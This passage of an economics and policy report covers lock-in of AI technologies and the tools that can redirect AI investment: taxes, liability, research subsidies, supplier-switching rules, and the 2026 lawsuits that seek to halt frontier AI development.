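Keeping two technologies in use means giving up some of the benefits of scale. In Arthur's first example, a buyer's favourite is worth 10 and the other technology 8, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the one they chose. With 100 buyers, half preferring each technology, the totals are:

| Buyers using A | Buyers using B | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,395 |
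| 90 | 10 | 1,325 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,245 |

An even split reduces the total by 150, or about 11 per cent, while keeping ten buyers on B reduces it by 70. That loss could be worth accepting to have an alternative if A later proves harmful. But a technology with ten users may improve too slowly to replace one with ninety, so a small alternative probably needs research money as well as customers. With fewer than 40 buyers, an even split would be better than a single technology anyway, because suiting people's tastes would matter more than scale.

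More suppliers can also increase competition, which adds to the pressure to use AI that nobody has checked properly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out drawbacks in this one. Any such arrangement gets harder to maintain as the number of leading developers grows, because a single company that refuses puts pressure on all the others. Funding research into a different design, or keeping some production lines in human hands, would preserve an alternative without adding another leading developer.

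## Which public rules can redirect investment once it is under way?

A government that pays for research into a different kind of AI needs to know how long it will have to keep paying. Economists have studied this question mainly for energy, under the name "directed technical change", the idea that researchers improve whichever technology they expect to earn most from. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use clean or dirty machines, with scientists who can work on either.

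### Why research follows the leading technology

Scientists in the model build on earlier work, so an advance in the more developed technology is worth more. That technology usually has a larger market too. The less developed technology has one advantage, which is that its products are scarcer and sell at a higher price. If customers can easily replace one product with the other, this advantage is too small to matter. The profit from clean research, as a share of the profit from dirty research, is then roughly

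(*C*/*D*)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)).

*C* and *D* are the productivity of clean and dirty machines, α is the share of machines in production costs, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two products. The formula assumes that both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed.

Suppose α is a third, ε is 3 and clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones. Clean research then earns 40 per cent as much profit as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty machines and the gap keeps widening. To move them all to clean research, the government would need a subsidy that multiplies the profit from clean research by a little over 2.5. If research raises a technology's productivity by 2 per cent a year, clean machines would catch up in about 35 years, and the subsidy could end. If the government waited ten years, it would have to multiply the profit by 3.3 and keep paying for about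 45 years.

A temporary subsidy is enough only if the clean and dirty products are close substitutes (ε of at least 1.5 in this example) and the environment is still in good condition. If they are weaker substitutes, dirty production keeps growing even after all research has moved to the clean one, so the government has to restrain it permanently. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a research subsidy with a tax on dirty production, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would cut production more than necessary.

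### The test in the car industry

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested these ideas on car patents. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they used only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their data cover 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

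Fuel taxes vary between countries, and different carmakers have different main markets. The researchers used the countries where each carmaker had taken out patents before 1986 to estimate the fuel price it faced.

| Difference between companies | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price 10 per cent higher | About 10 per cent more | About 6 per cent fewer |
| Twice the stock of past clean patents | 24 per cent more | No clear difference |
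| Twice the stock of past dirty patents | 10 per cent more | 47 per cent more |

Companies therefore tended to continue the kind of research they already did, but higher fuel prices could redirect them. A later review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, reports ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices. Aghion and colleagues were surprised to find that public research subsidies had no significant effect in their main results, so their study is better evidence for taxes than for subsidies.

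An electricity tax would probably encourage AI companies to develop models that use less power, but the effect could be weaker than for cars. In the earlier data-centre example, electricity made up $15 of the $100 cost of a unit of computing, so a 10 per cent rise in its price would add only 1.5 per cent to the total. The tax would also not favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, and a tax office cannot measure that difference as it can measure fuel or electricity.

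### Replacing workers or assisting them

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argues that firms invest too much in replacing workers. Suppose an inspector costs the oven maker $60,000 a year and a camera system that does the same work costs $55,000. The company saves $5,000 by switching. If the inspector moves to a job that produces $60,000 of output, society also gains $5,000. But if the best job available produces only $45,000, society has spent $55,000 on equipment to free up labour worth $45,000, and the company has no reason to take that $10,000 loss into account.

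Taxes can make this worse. In 2020, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective US tax rate on labour was between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s, before falling to about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. In their model, better-balanced taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent. Directed technical change is another concern, because the market for tools that replace workers grows as firms replace more of them.

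One objection is that cheaper equipment can also create jobs by making a factory more competitive. In 2021, E. Mark Curtis and colleagues found that American factories that benefited from tax breaks on equipment bought more of it and employed more people. This is good evidence against assuming that such tax breaks destroy jobs, but most of that equipment was not designed to do a person's whole job.

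Another objection is that the same tool can assist workers or replace them. A camera that points out possible cracks assists an inspector, but if the oven maker then keeps one inspector instead of four, the camera has replaced three. Companies could easily claim a subsidy for "assistive AI" and cut staff anyway.

In 2023, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing labour and equipment more equally and funding research on tools that complement workers. They also proposed a government centre of AI expertise that could advise public bodies on what to buy. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further. They would cap the resources that AI can use, treat AI as a commons, and favour tools that people control rather than agents that act by themselves. A cap would limit total resource use even if efficiency gains led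 people to use more computing, but it would not determine whether AI assisted workers or replaced them.

### What each kind of rule changes

| Instrument | What it changes | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | The price of a harmful choice | Tax authorities | They can't measure the harm, or firms move abroad |
| Liability | What a firm expects to pay for doing harm | Victims and courts | The firm can't pay, or nobody can prove what caused the harm |
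| Limits on use | What firms may do | Inspectors and regulators | Firms evade them, or they block useful work |
| Research subsidies | Which alternatives exist | Funding agencies | The money pays for work that firms would have done anyway |
| Competition and interoperability rules | The cost of leaving a supplier | Competition regulators | Every supplier sells much the same thing |
| Public computing capacity | Who can afford to test an unusual idea | The agency that runs it | It is too small, or suits only the leading designs |

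Limits on use can be hard to enforce when a service is available online. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more people used software that gets around such blocks. A rule against using AI to set the pace of a production line would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can visit a factory.

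Taxes on AI capacity have their own problem. In Pinter's model, even a tax on every sector made people only very slightly better off.

### When liability works better than a ban

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans compares four ways to deal with a technology already known to be harmful. A ban on research does worst because firms can keep using the existing version. A ban on using the technology is better. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as that ban because it still allows an improved version whose benefits outweigh the harm.

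In Gans's model, liability does at least as well as the tax. A regulator can tax only a harm it already knows about, so a new alternative starts out untaxed. Under liability, firms know they will have to pay if the alternative also turns out to be harmful, so they weigh that risk before adopting it.

In the earlier example from Gans's model, technology A had advanced once and did 15 units of harm, while nobody had yet used B. The table uses the same numbers to show society's expected gain, averaged across industries, after another round of research.

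| Rule | If B has a 20% chance of being harmful | If B has a 40% chance of being harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80 | 2.51 |
| Ban on research into A | 0.75 | −0.38 |
| Ban on using A | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Tax on A | 3.63 | 2.18 |
| Liability, up to what the technology earned | 3.67 | 2.47 |
| Liability for all the harm | 3.68 | 2.69 |

Gans's ranking holds in both columns. But when B has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, having no rule is better than every rule except full liability. The other rules push too many scientists towards B, which is less developed and may be just as harmful.

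The last two rows differ because firms can't always pay for the harm they do. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $20 million, so it will spend too little on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer would cover such a large loss.

Liability is also a poor remedy for irreversible harms such as death, which a court award can't undo. It is poorly suited to slow harms with many causes too. If technicians gradually forget how to inspect an oven, it would be hard to prove which product was responsible. Gans accepts that the case for prohibition is stronger when the harm is so large that no likely improvement could outweigh it. The model also leaves out the cost of undoing a choice that liability failed to prevent.

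### Making it easier to change supplier

The European Union's Data Act addresses switching costs. Its main rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A cloud provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and normally has to complete the move within 30 days after the notice period ends. If that isn't technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months. It can charge no more than its own costs for the move, and from 12 January 2027 it can't charge at all. But it can still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

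The law also requires connected machines that go on sale after 12 September 2026 to give their users direct access, where feasible, to the data the machines produce. This would help the oven maker pass its sensor readings to a rival vendor, but the company's other switching costs would remain.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped their fees for customers moving their data elsewhere in early 2024, shortly after the Data Act was passed. British regulators were investigating the same fees at the time, so the Act may not be the only reason. Whether many more customers will leave is less clear. Britain's competition authority reported in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers changed provider each year, and found technical barriers to switching as well as fees.

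Easier switching can help customers who stay, too. In 2003, American mobile phone users gained the right to keep their numbers when they switched carriers. The economist Minjung Park found that within seven months, prices fell by nearly 7 per cent for plans with the most minutes, but by about 1 per cent for those with the fewest. Cloud providers might also cut prices to keep their customers, although moving a factory's software is much harder than moving a phone number.

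Competition rules can redirect research as well. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced the telephone company Bell to license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Bell could still shut rivals out of the market for telephone equipment, so access to its patents was not enough there. An AI developer that gained access to a rival's technology might similarly achieve little if it couldn't also get chips or customers.

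### The lawsuits of 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute and begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

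Private groups can sue under this statute only if they have lost money or property. These groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible, but the groups would still have to prove that the companies broke the law.

Such an order would resemble the research ban that Gans ranks last, because people could go on using existing models. But the groups mainly worry about much greater harm from more capable models, including a permanent loss of control. Gans's ranking doesn't cover harm on that scale. A halt would change little for the oven maker, since its present system would keep running.

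State governments have brought cases too. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that is still pending. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but the July attack had already given OpenAI a strong reason to stop.

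The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also concerns the July attack. It seeks penalties from OpenAI for past harm and an order to prevent more. If the state won, other developers would have a clearer idea of what careless testing could cost them.

Another case could make it harder for companies to slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". The users say the agreement illegally restrains competition, and Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes that it may have harmed paying subscribers. Competition law can therefore help customers leave a supplier, but it can also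 discourage rivals from agreeing on safety limits. A government could resolve this conflict by setting the limits itself or by exempting such agreements from competition law.

### When the rules themselves become locked in

Rules can also keep an industry on its present path. American regulators wrote many of their nuclear safety rules with light-water reactors in mind, which made other designs harder to license. In 2019, after light-water reactors had dominated the industry for half a century, Congress gave regulators until the end of 2027 to write rules that would suit any design.

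Complying with a rule can also be easier for large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market had become 17 per cent more concentrated. Google's share grew relative to its rivals'. The number of suppliers later recovered. AI rules that required expensive tests from every developer could have a similar effect, and the largest companies might then defend those rules against reform.

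Definitions can go out of date even faster. California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than that, so many of them may fall outside the definition. As algorithms improve, the same threshold will cover a smaller share of capable models.

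To deal with this, the law requires the state's technology department to review the definitions by January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to change them. But the legislature can ignore the advice, and each review gives companies another chance to lobby for weaker rules.

A review clause is less disruptive than an expiry date like the one that caused the rush to build American wind farms in 2012, but it is easier to ignore. Lawmakers could make it harder to ignore by adding a trigger. Texas, for example, could have stopped granting new tax exemptions to data centres once the cost reached twice the original estimate of $14 million, unless the legislature voted to continue. Companies that already had exemptions could have kept them, and lawmakers would have had to reconsider the policy long before it cost $1 billion a year.
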